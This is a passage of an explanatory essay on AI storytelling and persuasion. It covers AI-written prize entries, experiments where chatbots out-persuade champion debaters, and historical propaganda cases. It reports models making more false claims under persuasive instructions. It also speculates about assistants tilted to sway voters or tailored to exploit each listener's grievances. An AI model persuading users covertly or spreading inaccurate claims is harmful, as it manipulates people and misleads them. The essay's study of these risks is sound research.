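The dispute is not evidence of how well AI writes, though it is sometimes cited as a milestone for machine writing. If the Foundation is right, a man wrote the story the judges admired. AI did far better than in any controlled test if his accusers are right, but they have not proved their claim. The case does show how hard it is to settle who wrote a finished text. Detectors would help even less with a model fine-tuned on one author's books, since Pangram missed 97% of the passages such models produced.

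Other prizes soon faced similar questions about AI use. In November the Caine Prize for African Writing confirmed Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as its 2026 winner after a review found "no evidence" of generative AI (Brittle Paper, *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review*, 2026). The same month Philippe Jaenada won the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize, and then acknowledged using AI in his novel (Euronews, *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel*, 2026). He told critics that his use was limited and playful (Blick, *Polémique au Goncourt*, 2026). The Japanese novelist Rie Qudan had also described her use as limited after an earlier award, estimating that AI wrote about 5% of the text. Books written partly with AI, like these two, are hard to classify as the work of either a person or a machine.

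### Whether readers mind

The blind tests leave out what Irene Tracey cared about at Davos, which is knowing that a person wrote the book. Experiments with labels suggest that she isn't unusual. Asano and Bastos summarise a 2024 study by Proksch and colleagues, in which readers consistently gave identical texts higher marks when they were labelled as written by a human than when they were labelled as written by AI.

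Without a label, people often mistake AI writing for human writing. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, readers without special expertise did worse than chance at telling AI poems from poems by famous poets. They also rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty, which partly explains why they thought humans had written them. So a reader who prefers human writing can still choose an AI poem because it seems better, and assume a human wrote it.

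The expert writers in the fine-tuning study had a similar experience. A few weeks after judging, 21 of them learned in interviews that they had sometimes chosen AI passages over human ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that many lost confidence in their own taste, and some decided that the point of writing was the process and intention behind it, not the beauty of the result. Tracey made the same point about Usain Bolt, so this may be more than sour grapes.

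Ordinary readers have also picked AI fiction when free to choose. According to the forum post *Award-Winning AIs*, a fantasy novel won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. AlphaPolis then found that AI had written most of it, and cancelled the book and a planned manga. Asano and Bastos mention a poor-quality AI-generated book about the 2023 Maui wildfires that appeared within days of the disaster and became an Amazon bestseller. It sold because buyers wanted something on the fires quickly.

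These cases show that a general preference for human authors doesn't stop people from choosing machine-made work. The preference may still be sincere, because many of the readers probably didn't know that a machine had made what they chose. It would be more revealing to see what people buy when they know both the label and the price. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they can't determine this from their blind study, but they suspect that price could matter as much as the label. Someone who would choose a human novelist at the same price might still buy the machine's thriller if it cost a tenth as much.

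Harari's proposal that AI should have to identify itself would therefore help human authors, but only if it can be enforced. Detectors miss most fine-tuned text, and reviewing five short stories takes a month, so publishers mostly have to take writers at their word. ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?* quotes the Commonwealth Foundation as saying that, without a reliable detector, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust".

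### Which kind of better

This evidence covers only one of the four things that "better at storytelling" could mean: whether readers prefer AI's stories. They often do when the text is short, the AI was given the plot, and they aren't told who wrote it. There is less evidence on complete stories, and the verdicts are less favorable to AI.

Blind tests can't show whether people would accept a machine as an authority, because authority depends on knowing who is speaking. They also can't show whether a story would get a crowd to act together, since each reader chooses alone and never learns what the others chose. Testing whether a machine's words change minds requires experiments on persuasion, which measure what people believe afterwards rather than which passage they liked.

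## Whether skill with words changes minds

In a persuasion experiment, people usually rate how far they agree with a statement, hear somebody argue for it, and then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average change in agreement compared with a group that nobody tried to persuade, measured in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. If average agreement ends at 50 in that group and 60 among people who heard the argument, the effect is 10 points.

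AI can now persuade people better than champion debaters can, at least in writing. But it seems to do so by supplying a lot of information quickly rather than by telling better stories, and most of the effect fades within months.

### AI against champion debaters

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations, and registered their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, people typically spent about 14 minutes discussing one of ten British policy proposals with either a human or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

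The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They began with random members of the public, then held a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Finally, they recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals that everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

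| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's. Among listeners who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

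Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. When they debated again, they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on listeners rose by only about one point, which could be chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

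When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The slowed AI was not obviously handicapped by the number of exchanges, since its conversations averaged 6.4 and the debaters' averaged 4.7.

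The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a typical AI conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any advantage for AI. They can't say why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a given listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

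When limited to human speed and length, AI argued about as well as a well-prepared champion. Without those limits, it won because it could produce several times as much argument in the same fifteen minutes. That is a big practical advantage, but it is a different skill from the one Harari describes. Strictly speaking, the result doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because people can change their minds about a policy without doing that.

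### Pennies for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

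The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or physical presence. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better face to face, but they cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages. Giving up a penny from a bonus just received is also a small sacrifice. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

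### Stories against facts

The AI that beat the debaters was following instructions to supply information, so its success is little evidence about storytelling. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had compared information and storytelling directly in 2025, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction, only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. The table shows how much larger or smaller the effect was with each of the other seven.

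| What the instructions told the model to do | Difference from the basic instruction |
|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | +2.29 points |
| Free choice: use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling: share experiences and build a compelling narrative | −0.02 |
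| Moral reframing: appeal to the listener's values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |

Information had the largest total effect, at 10.6 points. Storytelling made no detectable difference, and its true contribution probably lies between about −0.5 and +0.4 points. The four estimates behind the average were −0.64, +0.75, +0.32 and −0.80, and chance could explain any of them.

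A model that told stories still moved opinion by about 8.3 points, although its conversations usually contained far fewer checkable claims than those of a model told to give information. Telling stories worked as well as the model's default approach, but less well than giving facts.

Storytelling may have been at a disadvantage because the storyteller was a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues warned participants beforehand that they might be talking to an AI, and a story of personal hardship is less persuasive if the listener suspects that nobody lived through it. The 2026 experiments partly test this explanation, because human persuaders could draw on their own lives. They said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues report that these conversations were no more persuasive than the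 fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the comparison doesn't separate storytelling from the other methods.

The advantage of information also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information instruction on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT considerably less persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction, but by only 12.7 points with the information instruction. These results weaken the case for facts, but they don't strengthen the case for stories because the experiments didn't test storytelling.

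All of these experiments also leave out much of what stories do in a society. Someone who grows up with a national history hears it for years from parents and teachers, and knows that classmates are hearing it too. Nine minutes of argument about a housing policy can't reproduce that. The experiments also recorded only people's own views. Under the norms instruction, listeners heard that others agreed. This hardly changed their own views, but nobody measured whether it changed what they expected other people to do, which was what mattered for Ana and Ben.

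### Letters from 2050

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave emotional storytelling a better chance to persuade. American parents read about two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some read a formal report. Others read the same content as a letter from an unnamed person living in 2050, written by GPT-4. A third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and GPT-4 wrote to them as that child, grown up.

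The letters raised parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by about 0.6 points on the researchers' scale. But support for a package of climate policies hardly changed. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letter than in the report group, and 0.05 points lower after the child's. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did so was three or four percentage points higher after a letter, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Hearing from their own child had no more effect than hearing from a stranger.

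The trial compared the letters with a factual report, so it shows only that turning the facts into a moving story didn't detectably make them more persuasive. The letters may still have persuaded people as much as the report did. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both versions of the future, and more did so in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480), so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the letters put off parents who cared least about the climate, that should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

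An unplanned analysis suggests why the extra empathy changed so little. Parents who read a letter rated the good future 0.3 to 0.4 points less likely on a seven-point scale. The questionnaire described that future as the one in which most of the public supports the climate policy. The letters may have made parents care more but feel less confident that others would join in. A story with both effects would leave a reader wanting to join in but holding back.

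Stories may have more influence on whether people defer to an AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation of it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and their decisions became no more accurate.

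These explanations gave reasons in prose, without characters or plots, so they are stories only in a loose sense. But they resemble what a loan officer might see when a bank's AI recommends rejecting an applicant, and a fluent explanation could keep the officer from checking the recommendation.

### More claims, fewer of them true

If a persuader gains from making more claims, it matters whether those claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check nearly 467,000 claims from the 2025 experiments, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% as accurate. But the instruction to give information, which was the most persuasive, also led some models to make more mistakes. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

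The falsehoods don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of trying to include as many facts as possible, which suggests that a developer could make a persuasive AI more truthful without making it less persuasive.

Listeners are unlikely to force developers to make their models accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Mercier's epistemic vigilance should have helped listeners notice false claims, but someone who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on whoever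 builds and runs the AI. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Knowing the listener

Many people fear AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. The 2025 experiments tested this in several ways, giving models the listener's starting opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes their age, gender, politics and other details. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, while telling the model to use facts added about five times as much.

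Harari's worry about intimacy concerns closeness, not just knowing facts about somebody, but everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows, and they doubt that AI's advantage over strangers would hold against persuaders the listener trusts. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could be more persuasive to somebody who had confided in it for a year. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, which is some sign that people warm to these systems quickly. But they rated it higher on almost everything, so they may just have felt well disposed towards a partner that had convinced them. It is still unclear whether attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive, and a companion that suddenly started campaigning might lose its user's trust.

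Telling people that a message was written by AI may not stop it from persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and others, in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This weakens the case for Harari's proposal that AI should have to identify itself, at least as a defence against persuasion. Labels did lower readers' ratings of fiction, perhaps because people care more about who wrote a novel than who wrote a policy argument.

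### Bigger models, adverts and voters

An earlier experiment, published in March 2025, suggested that there is a limit to how persuasive short messages can be. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the team had 24 models write messages of about 200 words and showed them to nearly 26,000 Americans. A single message moved opinion by 5.77 points on average, about as much as one written by a person. Larger models did only slightly better, mainly because they were more likely to write a coherent message that stayed on topic. The team estimated that a model ten times the size of the largest might move opinion by less than one additional point.

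Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In the 2025 experiments, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Changes to later training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a small model that anyone can download write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, while a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as a version of GPT-4o. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

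Chen and colleagues compared AI with what campaigns do now. In August 2025 they showed some people a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the subject with a chatbot. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. These figures count people who took the persuader's side, so they aren't comparable with the 13 points in the debating experiments. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns, which took far more of people's time than the video did. A campaign can show a short advert to people who would never agree to a conversation about tuition fees.

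People's choice of candidate could be harder to influence than their opinion on fees. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in three elections with 12 models in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Chen and colleagues say that information-based instructions made those models more persuasive too. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, a commentary on this research from the think tank AEI, notes that campaigns traditionally try to provoke fear, anger or hope, whereas the chatbots did best when they stayed calm and discussed evidence. Lin and colleagues compared their effects with those of adverts in older experiments, but Chen and colleagues caution that the participants and settings were different.

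### What is left after a month

In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and found that between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. Other participants had only read a 200-word message by the same model. The message was clearly weaker at first, with an effect of 6.1 points compared with 8.8 for a conversation. Surprisingly, the two effects were almost equal a month later, at 3.0 and 3.2 points. The margins of error are wide, but the extra persuasion from talking seems to have mostly worn off.

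The 2026 team waited longer, questioning 2,782 of its participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to tell apart from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Because some of the effect lasted for months, it is hard to dismiss all of it as people saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

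### An estimate of reach

These figures allow a rough estimate of how far a persuasive AI could move a whole country. The calculation is an illustration and not a finding of any of these studies:

change in average opinion = effect × share that lasts × share of voters reached

Suppose talking to a campaign's AI moves voters' opinions by an average of 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, 40% of that shift lasts until the vote, and 5% of voters talk to the AI. Average opinion across all voters then moves by 13 × 0.40 × 0.05, or about 0.26 points, without counting the effect of any opposing campaign. The table shows the result for different lengths of time and different shares of voters reached.

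| Time since the conversation | 1% of voters reached | 5% reached | 50% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day (100% of the effect remains) | 0.13 points | 0.65 points | 6.5 points |
| One month (40%) | 0.05 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Ten months (14%) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

These figures are points of agreement, not percentages of the vote. Many people could shift slightly without changing sides, though even a small shift might decide a very close election. An opposing campaign would also reduce the effect. If it had an equally good AI and reached 4% of voters, the net change after a month would be about 0.05 points.

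The number of voters AI reaches matters more than its skill with words. If its immediate effect rose from 13 points to the 15.9 found in the most persuasive combinations, the effect across all voters would rise only from 0.26 points to 0.32. Reaching 10% of voters instead of 5% would double the 0.26 to 0.52. But reaching more voters is hard, because few would talk to a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid, as the volunteers in these experiments were.

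The company behind a popular assistant already has that attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If the company tilted its assistant's answers, the right-hand side of the table would apply, though 13 points is probably too high because most people wouldn't get a quarter of an hour of dense argument. After the voter experiments appeared, the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky asked in Scientific American how people could guard against, or at least detect, a model built around an anti-democratic ideology.

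Repetition could also make up for fading. Suppose a monthly conversation shifts someone's view by 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. If each conversation adds its full effect, the shift eventually moves between about 9 points just before a conversation and 22 just after. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the shift never exceeds 13. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or build on it. For an assistant that people consult every day, the answer would matter more than a few more points of persuasiveness.

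## What earlier stories and media did to societies

Persuasion experiments measure one person's views at a time, usually after a single conversation, so they can't show what happens when a whole county watches the same film or a whole country listens to one radio station. There are many historical examples, but a film that draws crowds in violent places may not have caused the violence. The most useful studies therefore rely on chance differences in exposure, such as a hill that blocked a radio signal, to compare people who received a story with similar people who didn't.

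### A film and the Ku Klux Klan

*The Birth of a Nation*, a three-hour silent film by D.W. Griffith, opened in 1915. It portrays the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group that had broken up in the 1870s, as heroes and Black men as predatory villains. About 10 million people saw it within two years, roughly a fifth of white American adults.

*The Birth of a Nation* needed special projectors and a full orchestra, so touring companies took it from town to town for almost five years. Ang (2023) used newspaper advertisements to work out when the film reached each of 621 counties. In the month after it arrived, lynchings were about four times as common as usual. Lynchings were rare, though, so by a rough calculation from Ang's figures, this amounts to three or four extra ones across all those counties. On the standard test, chance alone would produce a jump that large about 6% of the time, and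 the similar jump in race riots about 30% of the time. Ang found stronger evidence by shuffling the film's arrival dates 500 times, as only two of the shuffled schedules gave a bigger rise in lynchings. *Mickey*, a comedy that sold far more tickets, was not followed by similar rises in violence.

Ang also asked whether the film helped to revive the Klan. Distributors might have favoured places where the Klan would have grown anyway, so Ang compared counties that had a cinema in 1914, before the film came out, with counties that didn't. A cinema made a screening more likely but shouldn't have attracted the Klan by itself. Consistent with this, in Kansas, where the governor banned the film, counties with an early cinema were no more likely to get a Klan chapter. Using this method, Ang estimated that a screening raised a county's chance of having a chapter by 1930 by 66 percentage points.

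The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The raw difference between counties that showed the film and counties that didn't is 31 points (56% against 25%). For counties with few church members, Ang's method gives an increase of 101 points, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 100. Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, goes further. He calls the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall without the film.

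Any effect The Birth of a Nation had on the Klan's growth came with help from organizers. A preacher named William Simmons founded the new Klan six months after the premiere and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes in Atlanta. Even so, historians know of only five chapters before the end of 1919. By 1925 there were 1,047, and most of the growth came after the Klan set up a recruiting department in 1920. The film gave recruiters a look for the new Klan, since the original Klan had no standard white robes and never burned crosses.

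Ang found no change in voting and suggests that part of the effect was coordination, because a cheering audience showed racists how many others felt the same way. The larger estimate in counties with few church members fits this, since people there had fewer other ways to organise. Persuasion may have contributed too, since white schoolchildren in a 1931 study became more prejudiced after seeing the film.

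In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) studied the same film and found that its racist retelling of the Civil War also moved opinion towards national reunification. White Northerners and Southerners grew closer through a story that made Black Americans their common enemy. A story can strengthen cooperation among some members of a society by excluding others.

### Small families on Brazilian television

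The families in Brazil's soap operas were much smaller than real ones. Most of the leading female characters had no children, while many viewers had several. Globo, the network that made most of these programmes, reached different parts of the country in different years. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) compared births before and after it arrived.

Women in areas of Brazil that the television network Globo reached had fewer children. Their chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5% of the average. The drop was largest among poorer women and among women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than started later. Parents also gave their children names from the programmes, so the plots seem to have mattered as well as television itself.

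The main worry is that Globo may have expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but the transmitters were not placed at random. The 5% effect is also small compared with the fall in Brazilian fertility over those decades, which had many other causes. Still, the soap operas changed how many children couples chose to have, an important decision, without any explicit argument, and couples could act without waiting for their neighbours.

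### A radio drama after the genocide

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. In the story, two villages quarrel over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A boy and a girl, one from each village, fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

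*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested the programme with a randomised experiment, the strongest design among these historical cases. Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and assigned one of each pair to *New Dawn* and the other to a soap opera about health. In each community, 40 adults gathered monthly for a year to hear four episodes together.

*New Dawn* hardly changed what people privately believed. Its listeners were no more likely to accept that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share the blame, although the programme taught both. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. But their answers about how people should behave changed. Someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening. Listeners were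 also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

They acted on this too. At the end of the year the researchers gave each community a portable stereo to share and quietly recorded the discussion about who should keep it. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed handing it to the local authority, and everyone agreed. The researchers counted one dissenting opinion across all six health groups and seven across the six *New Dawn* groups.

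This matters for the coordination account because researchers who measured only private beliefs would have concluded that the programme had failed. In the fishing game, Ana only needs to think Ben is more likely to turn up, and her opinion of fishing can stay the same. Paluck suggests that listening in a group mattered because people could see that their neighbours had also heard the programme, and whether they approved of it.

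But the experiment didn't test that explanation, because the health audiences also listened in groups. Both sets of listeners gave much the same answers when asked whether there was mistrust in their own community, the question closest to Ana's problem. *New Dawn* changed what people thought others should do more clearly than what they expected others to do. It also isn't clear whether new norms led people to speak up, or whether hearing neighbours speak up changed the norms. Paluck thinks both probably happened.

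### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu hardliners in Rwanda launched Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. It won listeners with popular music, gossip and phone-in shows. During the genocide it called for the extermination of the Tutsi and sometimes announced where to find particular people.

Rwanda's hills block radio signals to some villages but not to others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used this to compare 1,065 villages, measuring violence by how many people local courts later prosecuted. It estimated that full reception increased the number of perpetrators in a village by 62% to 69% compared with no reception. Few villages had full reception, so the national effect was smaller, at about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. Reception of the much less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, made no detectable difference.

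The militias accounted for 22,000 of those 51,000 people, and the station's effect on them spread beyond its audience. About 6,000 joined because of reception in their own village and about 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages. Militia violence hardly rose with reception until the signal covered enough of a village, and then rose sharply. The estimates are imprecise, but we would expect this pattern if each person's willingness to join depends on how many others will. An earlier version of *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012) included a mathematical model of this.

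RTLM could have this effect without making anyone hate their neighbours. Its broadcasts made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as enemies. Soldiers and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Many listeners also wanted their victims' cattle and sheet metal.

Other researchers doubt that the station mattered so much. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus points out that the violence was nationwide but the signal probably wasn't, and that killing started early in some places the station may not have reached. The tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed only about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast that named a person or place. Straus concludes that the station had a marginal but real effect, mainly by coordinating local elites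 and showing that the authorities wanted people to kill.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception isn't the same as listening. Researchers doing similar studies in other countries checked their signal maps against listening surveys, but Rwanda has no such data. The signal covered only 10% of the typical village's area. Danning also found that adding reception to the model didn't improve its predictions for villages that weren't used to fit it. That weakens the result but doesn't refute it, because a real cause with a modest effect may add little to a prediction.

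The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about 90% of participation in the genocide would have happened without RTLM. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) adds that an average effect of radio can't disprove Straus's main argument that such messages matter only when violence is already under way.

### German radio under two governments

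Germany is the best case for studying the effect of controlling a medium, because control of radio changed hands while the radio sets stayed where they were. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with stronger and weaker radio signals. From 1929 the democratic government used radio for political news that favoured it, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler took control of radio after becoming chancellor in January 1933, and by the election that March it was helping the Nazis.

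That election took place amid Nazi violence and arrests, so the votes don't simply measure what people had come to believe. Radio also worked unevenly under the dictatorship, even though the state controlled every station. According to Danning's summary, anti-Semitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but fewer to do so where anti-Semitism had been low.

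### Presses, Protestants and witches

Printing may have had a larger effect than any of these broadcasts, though nobody controlled it in the same way. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) found that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Presses might have gone to cities that were already open to new ideas, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, since printers spread outwards from there. The method fails if distance from Mainz affected religion in some other way, for example through trade routes or local politics. A city also often became Protestant because its council or prince decided it should, so the figure doesn't show that printing persuaded most residents.

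Printing also spread worse ideas. *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) followed 553 cities from 1400 to 1679. Witch trials became more likely after printers published witch-hunting manuals, above all the *Malleus Maleficarum* of the 1480s, and after neighbouring cities held their own trials. The study has no chance barrier to the manuals' spread, like the hills that blocked radio signals in Rwanda, so demand for the manuals may have come partly from places that were already worried about witches.

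The manuals are a useful comparison for AI because they didn't need a mass audience. A text can affect thousands of people who never see it if its readers hold office. Few villagers could read Latin, but a magistrate could, and the *Malleus* explained how to question a suspect and run a trial.

### Campaigns and news feeds

Most attempts to influence people achieve far less. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on the letters, phone calls and visits used in American campaigns. Its best estimate of their average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect had usually faded by polling day. Campaigns did better when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had identified the voters who would care.

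Experiments with social media have also found little or no effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook during the 2020 American election. For three months they reduced how much content from like-minded sources about 23,000 users saw by around a third, and detected no change in political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) found that showing users of X more or fewer posts hostile to the other party changed their feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Their experiment lasted only ten days, so it can't show what years of such posts would do.

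Part of the gap between these results and the historical ones comes from how researchers choose cases. They study *The Birth of a Nation* and RTLM because something terrible followed, and nobody looks for the effects of the thousands of films after which nothing notable happened. Kalla and Broockman, by contrast, counted ordinary campaigns as well as memorable ones.

The designs also measure different things. An experiment that changes one person's feed and nobody else's misses any effect that depends on a whole community seeing the same thing. In Rwanda, nearly three-quarters of RTLM's estimated effect on militias came through neighbouring villages. An experiment that gave radios to random individuals and compared them with the people next door would have missed most of that effect.

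### What made the difference

Control of a medium clearly affects how it influences people, as German radio did within a few weeks in 1933. But control isn't necessary for a large effect, since neither Griffith nor Luther controlled his medium, and the backlash in less anti-Semitic towns shows that it isn't sufficient. A government could order AI companies to change their assistants' answers, much as Hitler's government changed the radio, but users might not notice the change as easily as German listeners did. Whether several companies' models would all influence people in the same direction is a separate question.

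Public exposure matters most when people need to act together, because they usually need to know that others have heard the same message. Klan members and militias relied on one another, and they joined after messages they knew others had heard. The Brazilian couples could have fewer children without knowing what their neighbours were watching. So private exposure can change private behaviour, slowly and on a large scale. By default, AI is better placed to influence private behaviour than collective action, because its conversations are as private as the Dole campaign's phone calls. That would change if people posted AI-made stories where crowds could watch each other react.

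RTLM was dangerous because the people who could punish killers were on the killers' side. Rwanda's institutions were not exactly weak, since the government could organise killing down to the village level. Officials in much of the United States likewise let lynch mobs go unpunished, and it took princes and city councils to make Protestantism the official religion of a place. When courts and police oppose a story, it has to overcome the penalties they impose, as a rumour does when the village fines anyone who fishes alone. An AI that told people to ignore the courts would usually face that obstacle, but one that drafted judgments or advised the police would not. It would be more like the *Malleus*, which reached people who already had the power to put it into practice.

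Existing grievances make a message more effective, but the evidence is more mixed than the German case suggests. In Ang's study, racial violence followed the film mainly in places that already had a history of it, while Klan chapters appeared almost everywhere, including places without that history. The chapters that survived into the 1960s were mostly in counties with a history of violence. Resentment may matter more for turning a story into violence, or keeping a movement alive, than for getting people to join.

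AI could exploit grievances better than a broadcaster can. The Nazis had to broadcast the same programmes to towns where they would work and towns where they would backfire. A chatbot could give each listener a version that suits them, blaming bankers in one conversation and immigrants in the next. Tailoring reduces the risk of a backlash, but it also makes collective action harder because listeners no longer share one message. A propagandist would have to choose between avoiding backlash and making collective action easier, or use a common slogan with a different private justification for each person.

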